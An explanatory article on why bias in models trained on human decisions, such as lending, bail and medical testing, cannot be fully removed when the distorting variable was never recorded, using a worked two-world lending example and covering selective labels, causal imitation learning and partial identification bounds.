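# Limits of removing bias from models trained on human decisions when the distorting variable was never recorded

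## Human decisions as training data, and what the record leaves out

Developers train many machine learning models on records of human decisions, such as which applicants a bank lent to, which defendants a judge released before trial, which patients a doctor sent for a test, or which of two chatbot answers a rater preferred. These models can learn the errors and prejudices of the people who made the decisions. Debiasing procedures aim to remove those errors and prejudices by changing the data, the training or the model's outputs. But these procedures can only use what the records contain, and the records often lack whatever distorted the decisions, or the legitimate reason that would explain them. An unrecorded variable, written U, is anything that influenced a decision but is absent from the data, whether or not it was a proper influence.

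### How a decision becomes a label

Most of these models are trained by supervised learning, which uses examples that each pair a description of a case with a label, the answer the model should give. When a loan officer handles an application, the bank's system records characteristics of the applicant, called covariates (X), such as income and credit history. It also records the decision (D) and usually a group such as sex or ethnicity (G). If the officer approves the loan, the system later records whether the borrower repaid. A developer then picks one column of the resulting table as the label.

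If the developer picks the decision (D) as the target, the model estimates what the officers would have done with a similar application. If the developer picks repayment, the model predicts the true outcome (Y*), which is whether the applicant would repay the loan if it were granted.

An early case of copying comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London, where Dr Franglen wrote a program to screen applicants. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Franglen analysed how the admissions staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection. The Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body, later found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of some 2,000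 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program reproduced the panel's existing bias because Franglen had built it to agree with the panel. A model trained on D is also built to agree with the people who made the decisions, although it is not adjusted by hand as Franglen's program was.

Developers who have an outcome to predict usually train their models on it and discard the human judgement. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, attribute this partly to a belief that outcomes are more reliable. They studied child abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The models that assist them predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. But call workers must judge whether the child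 is at risk, and a child can be at risk even when removal isn't the right response. De-Arteaga and colleagues found cases that call workers treated as high risk but whose risk the removal label did not fully capture.

Many tasks have no outcome to use as a label, so the label is somebody's opinion. Radiology tools learn to predict radiologists' diagnoses, and hate speech filters learn to predict annotators' ratings. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, which sets out the STANDING Together recommendations, classifies labels that depend on individual discretion as at high risk of bias. It recommends that dataset builders document who chose the labels and how they were generated.

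### Four gaps in the record

People who decide cases usually have more information than the database holds. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a company that wanted to use machine learning for very small loans. Its data came from human loan officers, who may rely on "intangibles" that nobody records. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, give the examples of a physician who uses real-time test results and a social worker who weighs what a caller described over the phone. Many of these unrecorded reasons are sound. For example, a loan officer might refuse an applicant after hearing that the applicant's main customer has just gone bankrupt, but the file would show only that a person with an adequate income did not get a loan.

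The record also omits the source of a prejudice or an error, because people rarely write it down and may not be aware of it. Loan files have no field for an officer's dislike of an accent or tiredness at the end of a shift, so a refusal over an accent and a refusal over a bankrupt customer can leave identical entries. As a result, the share of a gap between groups that comes from prejudice is often not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it. Agreement among experts does not solve this problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training on experts' decisions where the experts appear consistent, but they warn that the consistency may come from a shared bias, and that checking this from the data requires a further assumption about what the experts were trying to achieve.

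The record also lacks outcomes for the people the decision-maker turned away, so nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this gap in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, list other examples in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing, credit and content moderation. D'Amour points out that the gap is one-sided. An evaluator can look up whether the borrowers a model would have refused did default, but has no outcomes for applicants the model would have approved and the loan officers refused.

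Selective labels do more harm when the decision-maker also acted on unrecorded information. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs). The training cases were emergency patients whom doctors had sent for catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart, and the label was whether a stent or bypass followed within ten days. Among patients of this kind, the models reached an AUC of 0.740 to 0.770. AUC is the probability that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5. Among patients whom doctors had not tested, the AUC for a major cardiac event within 30 days was 0.381 to 0.478, which is worse than guessing and means that patients with higher scores tended to be safer.

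Schubert and colleagues base their explanation on U. Some heart disease leaves no trace on an ECG, and doctors find it through symptoms or blood tests that the model does not receive. If a doctor tested a patient whose ECG looked normal, the patient probably had some other alarming sign. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with hidden disease, and the model learns this association. For patients with the same ECG, let *a* be the probability that doctors test a patient with the hidden disease, and *b* the probability that they test a patient without it. By Bayes' rule, the odds of hidden disease are multiplied by *a*/*b* among the tested and by (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) among the untested.

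Schubert and colleagues also simulated the process. With the most targeted testing, *a* is 0.815 and *b* is 0.135 for the lowest-risk ECG, so the odds of hidden disease rise about sixfold among tested patients with that ECG and fall to about a fifth of their former level among untested ones. For the highest-risk ECG, doctors test 90% of patients whether or not they have hidden disease, so the odds do not change. Reweighting the tested patients by their true testing probabilities prevented the reversed ranking, but those probabilities depend on information the model lacks. Reweighting by the ECG alone did not prevent it. The evidence from real patients is less direct because a cardiac event is only a stand-in for missed disease and can have other causes, although the ranking was also reversed when the outcome was death.

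Some organisations never collect data on group membership. The common application form for British universities in the 1980s did not ask about race. The screening process at St George's still discriminated by race, which it deduced from surname and place of birth, and the missing data made this hard to detect. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European-sounding names, against 5% at the Westminster Medical School, although St George's was the school the Commission condemned. Neither percentage means much without the corresponding share among applicants, which nobody could obtain. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the form.

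### Three meanings of "bias"

Removing bias from a model can mean quite different things. Statisticians use "bias" for systematic error, the gap between what a procedure yields on average and the quantity it should measure. Guerdan and colleagues use this sense when they call labels biased, meaning that the recorded label differs systematically from the outcome experts care about. Purely random mistakes are a separate problem, and *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* reserves the term "label bias" for systematic ones, such as underdiagnosing a disease in one group of patients.

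Differential treatment means treating two people differently because of their group when everything relevant about them, recorded or not, is the same. The legal doctrine of disparate treatment is similar. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, summarise it as the rule that two people should not be treated differently if they differ only in a protected attribute, such as age. They contrast it with disparate impact, where a policy is neutral on its face but has uneven consequences. For example, refusing loans to everyone without a credit history would affect younger borrowers most.

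A systematic error of judgement is a mistake that a decision-maker keeps making in the same direction, like a doctor who underestimates the risk of a heart attack in patients without chest pain. A loan officer who underrates every self-employed applicant makes such an error even if he treats self-employed men and women alike. Another officer may judge women's chances of repaying accurately and refuse them anyway, which is differential treatment without an error of judgement. Suppose an auditor compares approval rates for men and women with the same recorded income, but does not know about debts that the officer saw. If the women in the sample had more debt, the auditor's estimate of differential treatment will be statistically biased, even if the officer was neither prejudiced nor mistaken.

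### Confounding

Confounding is the distortion that arises when an unrecorded variable affects both the decision and the outcome. *Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) gives the example of corrective notes on social media posts. A post's inherent virality affects both its chance of getting a note and how far it spreads, so comparing posts with and without notes does not isolate the notes' effect. In lending, the bankrupt customer is an unrecorded variable of this kind. Officers turn down applicants with such bad news, so approved applicants repay more often than refused applicants with the same recorded income would have. A model trained on the approved applicants will therefore overestimate how often the refused ones would repay.

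Many methods avoid the difficulty by assuming that there is no unrecorded confounding. The assumption is that among people with the same recorded characteristics and group, the decision carries no further information about the true outcome:

P(Y\* | X, G, D = 1) = P(Y\* | X, G, D = 0)

Here D = 1 means that the decision-maker selected the person. Statisticians also call this assumption ignorability or unconfoundedness. If it holds, the outcomes of approved applicants can be used to estimate those of refused applicants of the same recorded type, provided that officers approved at least some applicants of every type. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that this condition fails whenever experts always turn down a certain kind of case. The equation can't be checked directly from the records, because its right-hand side concerns people whose outcomes nobody observed. *Confounder Detection via Treatment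 Intent* (2026) makes the general point that unobserved confounding can rarely be ruled out from the data alone.

In a causal diagram, arrows show influence. X and U each have an arrow to D, because the officer uses both, and an arrow to Y\*, because both bear on repayment. The problem comes from the path that runs from D back to U and on to Y\*. If U were in the data, an analyst could block that path by comparing people with the same U.

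Guerdan and colleagues draw a fuller version (with Z in place of U), in which the decision can itself affect the outcome. In "decision-dependent" tasks, such as granting a loan, releasing someone on bail or giving a medical treatment, the decision changes what happens next, and an unrecorded variable that influenced both decision and outcome is a confounder. Other tasks are "decision-independent". Estimating the nutritional content of a meal does not change the meal, and what the person estimating knows beyond the recorded data does not confound. That knowledge may even be useful, since the person and the model can each make up for information the other lacks. Guerdan and colleagues also put human annotation in this class, because a rater who calls a comment toxic does not alter the comment.

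Guerdan and colleagues count measurement error as a concern in both classes. In annotation, a rater's unrecorded mood or politics can still pull the rating away from what the developer wanted to measure. Medical testing does not fit neatly into either class. Sending a patient for catheterization does not change whether the patient already has a blocked artery, but it determines whether a diagnosis enters the record, and the ECG results suggest that this is enough for U to distort a model's predictions. Anyone assessing a dataset should therefore ask whether the decision affected the outcome or the recording of it.

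### Fairness metrics

A fairness metric is a statistic that an evaluator compares between groups. In the table, the example is a lender's model, and a positive case is an applicant who would repay. The definitions follow *FairBED* (2026) and, for calibration, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021).

| Metric | Definition | Whose outcomes it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The model approves the same share of each group | Nobody's |
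| True positive rate | Share approved among applicants who would repay | All applicants' |
| False positive rate | Share approved among applicants who would default | All applicants' |
| Equalized odds | True and false positive rates are both equal across groups | All applicants' |
| Calibration | Among applicants with the same score, the same share of each group would repay | All applicants' |
| Predictive parity | Among approved applicants, the same share of each group repays | Those of everyone approved |

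Selective labels affect these metrics unequally. Demographic parity involves no outcomes, so an evaluator can check it for every applicant. A true positive rate depends on how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, which the records don't show. The records are enough to check predictive parity for the officers' past decisions, because everyone they approved has an outcome, but usually not for a new model, because it will approve some people the officers refused. The true positive rate here treats repayment as the positive case, but many credit models predict default, so a "false positive" in those models is a good borrower flagged as a risk.

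## Why the same records fit a biased and an unbiased decision-maker

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited recorded data, together with the stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. In *A general theory of identification*, Basse and Bojinov (2020) define this using the set of situations the analyst considers possible, the data each situation would produce, and the value the quantity has in each. The quantity is identifiable if it has the same value in every situation that would produce the data at hand. For example, a number whose square is 4 could be 2 or −2, so the square identifies the number only if the analyst already knows its sign.

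To show that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to describe two situations that produce the same data but differ in that quantity. *Sequentially additive nonignorable missing data modeling using auxiliary marginal information* (2019) uses the standard term for such a pair, "observationally equivalent".

### The lending example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for the same loan. The two groups have identical recorded covariates (X), including income and credit history, so these cannot explain any difference between the groups. A loan officer approves 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. In each group, 10% of the approved borrowers default (60 in A and 40 in B). An auditor wants to know whether the officer discriminated against group B.

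In World 1, the officer notices a good sign that the file has no field for, such as a signed contract with a large customer. This sign is the unrecorded variable (U), and 60% of group A and 40% of group B have it. The officer approves everyone who has the sign and refuses everyone who lacks it. Applicants with the sign default 10% of the time, and those without it would default 30% of the time. The true default risk of each group is then:

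Group A: 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30% = 18%

Group B: 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 30% = 22%

Two applicants who are alike in this sign always get the same decision, so there is no differential treatment.

In World 2, the sign plays no part. Every applicant in both groups has a default risk of 10%, and the officer favours group A. Within each group, approval depends on things unrelated to repayment, such as the time of day. Differential treatment accounts for the entire 20-point gap in approval rates.

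| | In the records? | World 1: officer acts on the sign | World 2: officer favours A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, approved and repaid | Yes | 540 | 540 |
| Group A, approved and defaulted | Yes | 60 | 60 |
| Group A, refused | Yes | 400 | 400 |
| Group B, approved and repaid | Yes | 360 | 360 |
| Group B, approved and defaulted | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| Group B, refused | Yes | 600 | 600 |
| Group A, refused but would have defaulted | No | 120 | 40 |
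| Group B, refused but would have defaulted | No | 180 | 60 |
| True default risk, A and B | No | 18% and 22% | 10% and 10% |
| Approval gap that comes from differential treatment | No | 0 points | 20 points |

The recorded lines agree for a different reason in each world. In World 1, the 600 approved applicants in group A are the ones with the sign, and 10% of people with the sign default. In World 2, they are an arbitrary 600 people from a group in which everyone has a 10% risk. Either way, 60 of them default, and the same reasoning gives 40 defaults among the 400 approved applicants in group B. The worlds differ only in what the refused applicants would have done, which is never recorded. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, write the recorded outcome as Y = D × Y\*. This equals the true outcome for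 an approved applicant (D = 1) and zero for a refused applicant (D = 0), whatever the refused applicant would have done.

The records do not even show which group the officer favours. Suppose that 80% of group A and 40% of group B have the good sign, and that the officer approves everyone in B who has it but only three quarters of the people in A who do. This officer discriminates against group A, yet the approval rates are still 60% and 40%, and 10% of approved borrowers still default. Real loan data are even harder to interpret, because a loan goes ahead only if the applicant accepts the terms. Rambachan and colleagues point out that this choice may also depend on private information.

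### No procedure can be right in both worlds

A debiasing procedure that has only the records must return the same model in World 1 and World 2, because the records are the same in both. If the procedure uses random numbers, as most training does, each possible model is as likely in World 1 as in World 2.

The true risk in group A, however, is 18% in one world and 10% in the other, so any single estimate must be off by at least 4 percentage points in one of them. For group B, the error must be at least 6 points in one world. Differential treatment is either 0 or 20 points, so any single estimate of it must be off by at least 10 points in one world. Reporting a range instead of a single number could avoid these errors, but the range would not show whether the officer was biased.

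This argument does not depend on the type of model, so a larger neural network or a better training objective makes no difference. It also applies to audits, because any statistic an auditor computes from the records has the same value in both worlds. It does not rule out procedures that use something beyond the records, such as an additional assumption, a new variable, or outcomes for people the officer refused.

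The example illustrates a general theorem. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when there is no unrecorded confounding, and "missing not at random" when there is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) applies these terms to credit scoring, where outcomes are missing for refused applicants. In World 2, the officer approves 60% of the group A applicants who would repay and 60% of those who would default, so outcomes are missing at random once group is known. In World 1, the officer approves about 66% of those who would repay and 33% of those who would default, so outcomes are missing not at random.

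Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for any model in which outcomes are missing not at random, there is a model in which they are missing at random that fits the recorded data equally well. They split the fitted original model into one part that describes the recorded data and another that describes the missing values. They kept the first part and replaced the second with what the missing values would be if they were missing at random. For World 1, this means giving refused applicants the same 10% default rate as approved ones instead of 30%, which produces World 2. Such a counterpart therefore exists for any lender whose officers act on unrecorded signs of repayment, whatever the exact numbers.

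### Why more records do not help

Having too little data is a different problem. With 1,000 applicants from group A, the approval rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, and with 100,000 applicants the margin falls to about 0.3 points. But the larger sample doesn't help determine whether the true risk is 18% or 10%, because every additional refused applicant also has a blank outcome. Basse and Bojinov credit this distinction to the economist Koopmans, who coined the term "identifiability" in 1949. Koopmans separated problems caused by the variability of finite samples from limits that would remain even with infinitely many observations.

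Lenders have tried for decades to work out how refused applicants would have behaved, a practice known as reject inference. Banks have these applicants' characteristics on file, but *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed the methods and concluded that the distribution of these characteristics doesn't help unless the analyst makes additional assumptions. In the lending example, everyone has the same characteristics, so they can't show whether refused applicants would have behaved differently from accepted ones.

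*What can be estimated?* (2019) shows that some identifiable quantities are impossible to estimate, because arbitrarily small uncertainty about the population's distribution can change the answer without limit. An analyst who has shown that a quantity is identifiable under some assumption still has to ask how precisely it can be estimated from realistic data.

### Assumptions that restore identifiability

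Some statistical assumptions would let an analyst tell a biased decision-maker from an unbiased one. Suppose a bank records the profit on each loan, and its officers approve exactly those applicants whose loans would make money. The bank then sees only the upper part of the distribution of profits. If the analyst assumes that profits in the whole population follow a bell curve, they can work out the rest of the curve from the upper part, including the losses on loans the bank never made. But a distribution with the same upper part and a different lower part would fit the bank's records just as well, so the estimate for refused applicants comes from the assumed curve.

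In a smoking cessation trial, some participants did not report whether they had stopped smoking. *An exploration of the missing data mechanism* fitted a model in which a person's chance of reporting could depend on whether they had stopped. Such a model is not identifiable in general, because nobody sees the outcomes of people who did not report. The researchers made it identifiable, though "very weakly", by assuming that the effects were linear and did not interact. The estimated effect of the outcome on reporting was 1.561, with a standard error of 3.535, which is compatible with a strong effect in either direction.

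*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026) reanalyses 9,780 credit applications to a German bank, which accepted 4,000 of them and saw 169 default. An earlier analysis, which Bücker co-wrote, tested whether the bank picked out the better risks among applicants with the same recorded characteristics, which is the difference between World 1 and World 2. To make the answer identifiable, the analysts assumed that months at the current address was a shadow variable, meaning that it was related to repayment but had no separate influence on acceptance. The estimated effect of creditworthiness on acceptance was 6.845, with an interval from 0.99 to 12.70. An effect of zero would have meant that the bank had no information about risk beyond the recorded characteristics, so the result pointed towards World 1.

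But months at the current address barely predicted repayment. It scored 0.33 on a measure of predictive strength, far below Bücker's minimum of 10. Of the bank's 13 recorded characteristics, four passed the test of not influencing acceptance, and these scored at most 3.0. Only the credit bureau score met the minimum, but it was also one of the strongest influences on acceptance. Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a lender that selects applicants on their prospects of repayment will use whatever predicts repayment.

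Larger samples help only slightly when the shadow variable is very weak. In Bücker's simulations with a shadow variable whose correlation with the unexplained part of the outcome was only 0.05, 2% of the confidence sets (ranges of plausible values) had two finite ends with a sample of 500, and 7% did with a sample of 8,000.

In the lending example, the analyst's conclusion depends on what they assume. If they assume no unrecorded confounding, they rule out World 1 and conclude that the officer favours group A. If they assume instead that the officer applies one standard to everybody, they rule out World 2 and conclude that there is no differential treatment. A good fit to the data supports neither conclusion. Molenberghs and colleagues make a similar point about statistical tests for whether outcomes are missing at random. Such tests provide evidence only within a particular family of models,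 and the data cannot establish that the family is right.

An assumption can still be well founded. If a bank's officers never meet or speak to applicants and see only the recorded file, it is much less plausible that they saw a good sign the file leaves out. But the analyst knows this from how the bank works, and has to defend the assumption on those grounds. The economist Charles Manski calls the general trade-off the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". He writes in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty* that "the credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained."

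Some tasks also don't require the true level of risk. For example, a bank that can make a fixed number of loans may only need to know which applicants are safer than others. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) showed, in theory and on synthetic data based on bail decisions, that under certain conditions a model can rank people accurately even when it gets their level of risk wrong. The ranking stays accurate if the unrecorded variable distorts everyone's estimated risk by a similar amount. In World 1, a model trained on approved borrowers would predict a 10% risk for everyone, which is 8 points too low for group A and 12 points too low for group B. It would therefore rank the groups as equal even though group B is riskier.

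### What knowing the unrecorded variable would settle

If the bank had recorded U, the good sign, the auditor in World 1 could see that the officer approved everyone who had it and nobody who lacked it, in both groups. The auditor could then rule out World 2 and conclude that the officer applied the same rule to both groups. The default risk of applicants without the sign would still be unknown, because the officer never lent to any of them.

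It would also leave open whether relying on the sign is fair. Few people would object to relying on a signed contract with a customer. But the sign might instead be a wealthy relative who would cover missed payments. That could predict repayment equally well, and group B might have fewer wealthy relatives because banks turned down its members a generation ago. People can reasonably disagree about whether a relative's wealth is relevant when judging differential treatment. An auditor who thinks it is would clear the officer, while one who doesn't would compare applicants without regard to it and find the same 20-point gap as in World 2. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it concerns which reasons a lender may use.

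### Copying an expert who saw more

A developer might give up on estimating true risk and try only to match the officer's decisions. This is called imitation learning. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, estimates how often the expert took each action given the recorded inputs, then acts with the same frequencies. In the lending example, the cloned model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, choosing at random within each group because it has no other inputs.

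In World 2, the clone makes 1,000 loans with about 100 defaults, as the officer did, and repeats the officer's favouritism. In World 1, its loans would produce about 108 defaults in group A (18% of 600) and 88 in group B (22% of 400), for a total of 196, compared with the officer's 100. It also treats the two groups differently, which the officer never did. An applicant without the good sign now has a 60% chance of a loan in group A and a 40% chance in group B, whereas the officer would have refused both.

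*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) shows when a learner can match an expert who had more information. As in the lending example, imitation is impossible if two causal models agree on everything recorded and no single policy matches the expert's performance in both. In World 1, no policy that uses only the applicant's group can make 1,000 loans with a 10% default rate, since even lending only to group A would give 18%.

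In their driving example, drones film a motorway and record the speeds and positions of cars but not the tail lights, which drivers use to decide when to brake. In a simplified version where every variable is 0 or 1, the driver responds to the light and always gets the best outcome, a reward of 1. To a learner that sees only the recorded variables, the driver's actions look like coin flips. If it copies their frequencies perfectly, it gets an average reward of 0.5.

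Zhang and colleagues give an exact condition for successful imitation, the π-backdoor criterion. The learner needs a set of recorded variables that accounts for every link between the expert's action and the outcome, apart from the effect of the action itself. In a causal diagram, the set must block every path between the action and the outcome that remains after the arrows leaving the action are deleted. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert by copying how often the expert took each action given those variables. If none exists, the diagram alone does not make imitation possible. No set works in the driving example, because the tail light affects both the driver's action and the outcome. If the light influenced the driver but did not affect the outcome, speeds and positions would be enough.

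In lending, a learner can therefore match the repayment results of an officer whose hidden reasons had nothing to do with repayment, including one who acted on prejudice, as in World 2. It generally cannot match an officer whose hidden reasons predicted repayment well. The criterion also takes the causal diagram as given, so someone has to decide whether to draw an arrow from the unrecorded variable to repayment. The records in the lending example fit either choice.

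Using every recorded variable can make imitation worse. In a simulation based on the driving data, Zhang and colleagues added the braking of a car in the next lane, which was related to the tail light and, through the weather, to the outcome. A learner that left this variable out reproduced the expert's distribution of outcomes almost exactly, with a distance of 0.0018, while one that used every recorded variable was off by 0.2937. Zhang and colleagues also found that imitation is sometimes possible using the actual numbers in the data when it isn't possible from the diagram alone. This can happen when the action affects the outcome only through a recorded variable, because the learner can then aim to reproduce that variable instead.

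Later work has concentrated on experts who take many actions in a row. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) extends the theory to such sequences, using the example of a driver who hears car horns that a video dataset leaves out. Long sequences can also make up for some of the missing information. In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) separate information that only the expert saw from noise that neither the expert nor the learner saw, and use the history of each sequence to deal with both. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) explains that this history lets a learner infer what the expert was seeing. For example, a driver who has been slowing down for two seconds has probably noticed something ahead. A loan applicant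 usually gets a single decision, which leaves no such history.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) reports the most recent results, which come from simulated robots. Learners were trained to steer an ant-like robot through a maze by imitating an expert. The expert knew which way the robot was facing, but the learner had only a compass that the wind disturbed. Because the wind also affected the task, compass readings correlated with the expert's turns in the training data, but this correlation no longer held when the wind changed. Tagor and colleagues credit de Haan and colleagues with describing this kind of failure in 2019. Standard imitation methods almost never succeeded. The new methods, which ignored the compass, reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average across a set of such tasks. The learner never saw the robot's orientation, but the other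 recorded variables held enough information to approximate the expert. Tagor and colleagues knew which variable was misleading because they had designed the simulated environments, whereas a bank has no diagram of how its officers think.

All of these methods also assume that the expert is worth copying. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this assumption as the usual way around a lack of identifiability. If the learner cannot work out how good each policy is, it can at least match an expert who performs satisfactorily. An auditor cannot assume that a loan officer who may be prejudiced is such an expert. Inferring people's values from their behaviour is difficult for a related reason, which is that different combinations of values and mistakes can produce the same behaviour.

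## Bounds that hold whatever the unrecorded variable was

Even when records don't determine a quantity exactly, they can limit it to a range. In the lending example, the default risk in group A could be 18% or 10%, but it cannot be 50%. Even if all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, there would be only 460 defaults among 1,000 people. To economists, partial identification means working out which values are possible given the data and the stated assumptions. Those values are called the identified set.

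Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the idea to work from the 1920s and 1930s on fitting a line to data with measurement errors. Charles Manski began the systematic study of it in the late 1980s, starting with the problem of selectively observed outcomes.

### Filling in the missing outcomes with zeros and ones

Manski (1988), in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989, used a survey meant to measure what share of homeless people in Minneapolis had a home six months later. The survey's researchers interviewed 106 men but could find only 64 of them again, of whom 21 had a home. The share for all 106 men was between 20% (21 men), if none of the 42 missing men had a home, and 59% (63 men), if all of them did. Of 31 women, the researchers found 14 again and 3 had a home, which gives a range of 10% to 65%.

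The general rule for a yes-or-no outcome splits the average into two parts:

overall rate = (share observed × rate among the observed) + (share unobserved × rate among the unobserved)

The data fix everything in this equation except the last rate, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Setting it to 0 and then to 1 gives the worst-case bounds. For the lending example, they are:

Group A: from 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 0% = 6% to 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100% = 46%

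Group B: from 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 0% = 4% to 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 100% = 64%

An auditor bounds the difference between the groups by pairing the lowest possible risk for one with the highest for the other. Group B's risk minus group A's is at least 4 − 46 = −42 percentage points and at most 64 − 6 = +58, so group B could be much safer or much riskier than group A.

The width of each range equals the share of missing outcomes, which is 40 points for group A and 60 for group B. An auditor can work out how informative the bounds will be from the refusal rate alone, without knowing how many approved borrowers defaulted. In the Minneapolis survey, men who had once held better-paid jobs were harder to find again, so their ranges were wider. Manski estimated a range of 24% to 55% for men whose best job had paid $50 a week, and 23% to 66% for those whose best job had paid $600.

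Some outcomes have no natural limits. If a loan could in principle make or lose any amount, a bank can't bound its average profit per applicant, because the average depends on what the refused applicants would have made or lost. The same bounds still apply to the share of applicants who would cost the bank more than, say, $1,000, because that outcome is yes or no for each applicant. The bank can also bound the median profit if it observes more than half of the outcomes. In the lending example, it could do so for group A, where it approved 60% of applicants, but not for group B, where it approved 40%.

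### Sharp bounds

Bounds are sharp if they cannot be narrowed without new data or a further assumption. The bounds on default risk in the lending example are sharp because the bank's records are compatible with any number of would-be defaults, from 0 to 400, among group A's refused applicants. Anyone who reports a narrower range from the same records must have made a further assumption, whether or not they state it.

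Other bounds are correct but wider than they need to be. Molinari calls the resulting set an outer region and shows how easily one arises. Suppose an analyst observes two thirds of a population, and the observed values are spread evenly between 0 and 3. One third of the observed values lie between 1 and 2, so at least two ninths of the whole population must lie there. The analyst then calculates bounds on the share of people below 1 and separate bounds on the share below 2. Five ninths below 1 and six ninths below 2 would satisfy both sets of bounds, but would leave only one ninth between 1 and 2, less than the two ninths already observed there. Each set of bounds is sharp on its own, but together they allow combinations that the data rule out.

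### Expressing the unknown as a difference in risk

Rambachan and colleagues rewrite the calculation so that the unknown part is easier to reason about. For applicants with recorded characteristics *x*, and with Y\* = 1 meaning default, let δ(*x*) be the default risk of refused applicants minus that of approved applicants. Then:

overall risk(*x*) = risk among the approved(*x*) + share refused(*x*) × δ(*x*)

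In World 1, where the officer acts on a good sign missing from the file, refused applicants have a 30% risk and approved applicants a 10% risk, so δ is 20 points in both groups. The formula gives 10% + 0.4 × 20 = 18% for group A and 10% + 0.6 × 20 = 22% for group B. In World 2, δ is zero and both groups have a 10% risk. The worst-case bounds come from letting δ range from −10 to +90 points, since the risk of refused applicants must be between 0% and 100%.

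An analyst can now state an assumption as a limit on δ. Assuming no unrecorded confounding means setting δ to zero. A much weaker assumption is that refused applicants are at least as risky as approved ones with the same file, so δ is not negative. This raises the lower bound to 10% in both groups and narrows the range of possible gaps between them to −36 to +54 points, but both worlds remain possible. This assumption also needs defending, because an officer with mistaken ideas about who repays could have refused the safer applicants.

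### Why error rates are harder to bound

Default risk is a share of all applicants, which is a fixed number, but the true positive rate is a share of those who would repay, and that number is unknown. In group A, the officer approved 540 people who repaid. If *r* of the 400 refused applicants would also have repaid, the officer's true positive rate is 540 / (540 + *r*), which is 100% if *r* is 0 and about 57% if *r* is 400.

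| | World 1 | World 2 | Worst-case bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default risk, group A | 18% | 10% | 6% to 46% |
| Default risk, group B | 22% | 10% | 4% to 64% |
| Risk in B minus risk in A | +4 points | 0 points | −42 to +58 points |
| Officer's true positive rate, group A | 66% | 60% | 57% to 100% |
| Officer's true positive rate, group B | 46% | 40% | 38% to 100% |
| Officer's false positive rate, group A | 33% | 60% | 13% to 100% |
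| Officer's false positive rate, group B | 18% | 40% | 6% to 100% |

The two error rates in a group depend on the same unknown, so some pairs of values within their ranges are impossible. If the officer's true positive rate in group A is 100%, all 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, and the false positive rate must be 13%.

A new model's true positive rate has an unknown in the numerator as well as the denominator. Suppose the officer approved 600 people in group A, of whom 540 repaid, and refused 400. The model approves 500 of those 600, including 450 who repaid, and 100 of the 400 whom the officer refused. Let *s* be the number of those 100 who would repay, and *t* the number who would repay among the 300 whom both refused. The model's true positive rate is then (450 + *s*) / (540 + *s* + *t*).

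The sharp upper bound is 550 / 640, or 86%, with *s* = 100 and *t* = 0. The lower bound is 450 / 840, or 54%, with *s* = 0 and *t* = 300. Each calculation must use the same value of *s* in the numerator and the denominator. Dividing the largest possible numerator, 550, by the smallest possible denominator, 540, gives an impossible 102% because it sets *s* to 100 in the numerator and 0 in the denominator.

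With many types of applicant, the analyst has to search over all the values of δ(*x*) together. Rambachan and colleagues show that this search is a linear-fractional program, which maximises or minimises one linear expression divided by another, and they give a way to estimate the answer from data. Measures such as average squared error are easier to bound because the unknown enters them only as a sum, so the analyst can set δ(*x*) to the worse end of its range for each type of applicant separately.

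### Assuming that a treatment harms nobody

In papers from 1990 and 1994, Manski extended the bounds to treatment effects and showed that an instrumental variable, which shifts the decision but is unrelated to the outcome, can narrow the bounds. Treatment effects are harder to pin down than default risk because one outcome is missing for everyone. If 60% of the people who chose a job training course found work, the share who would have found work without it could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the course's effect on them lies between −40 and +60 percentage points.

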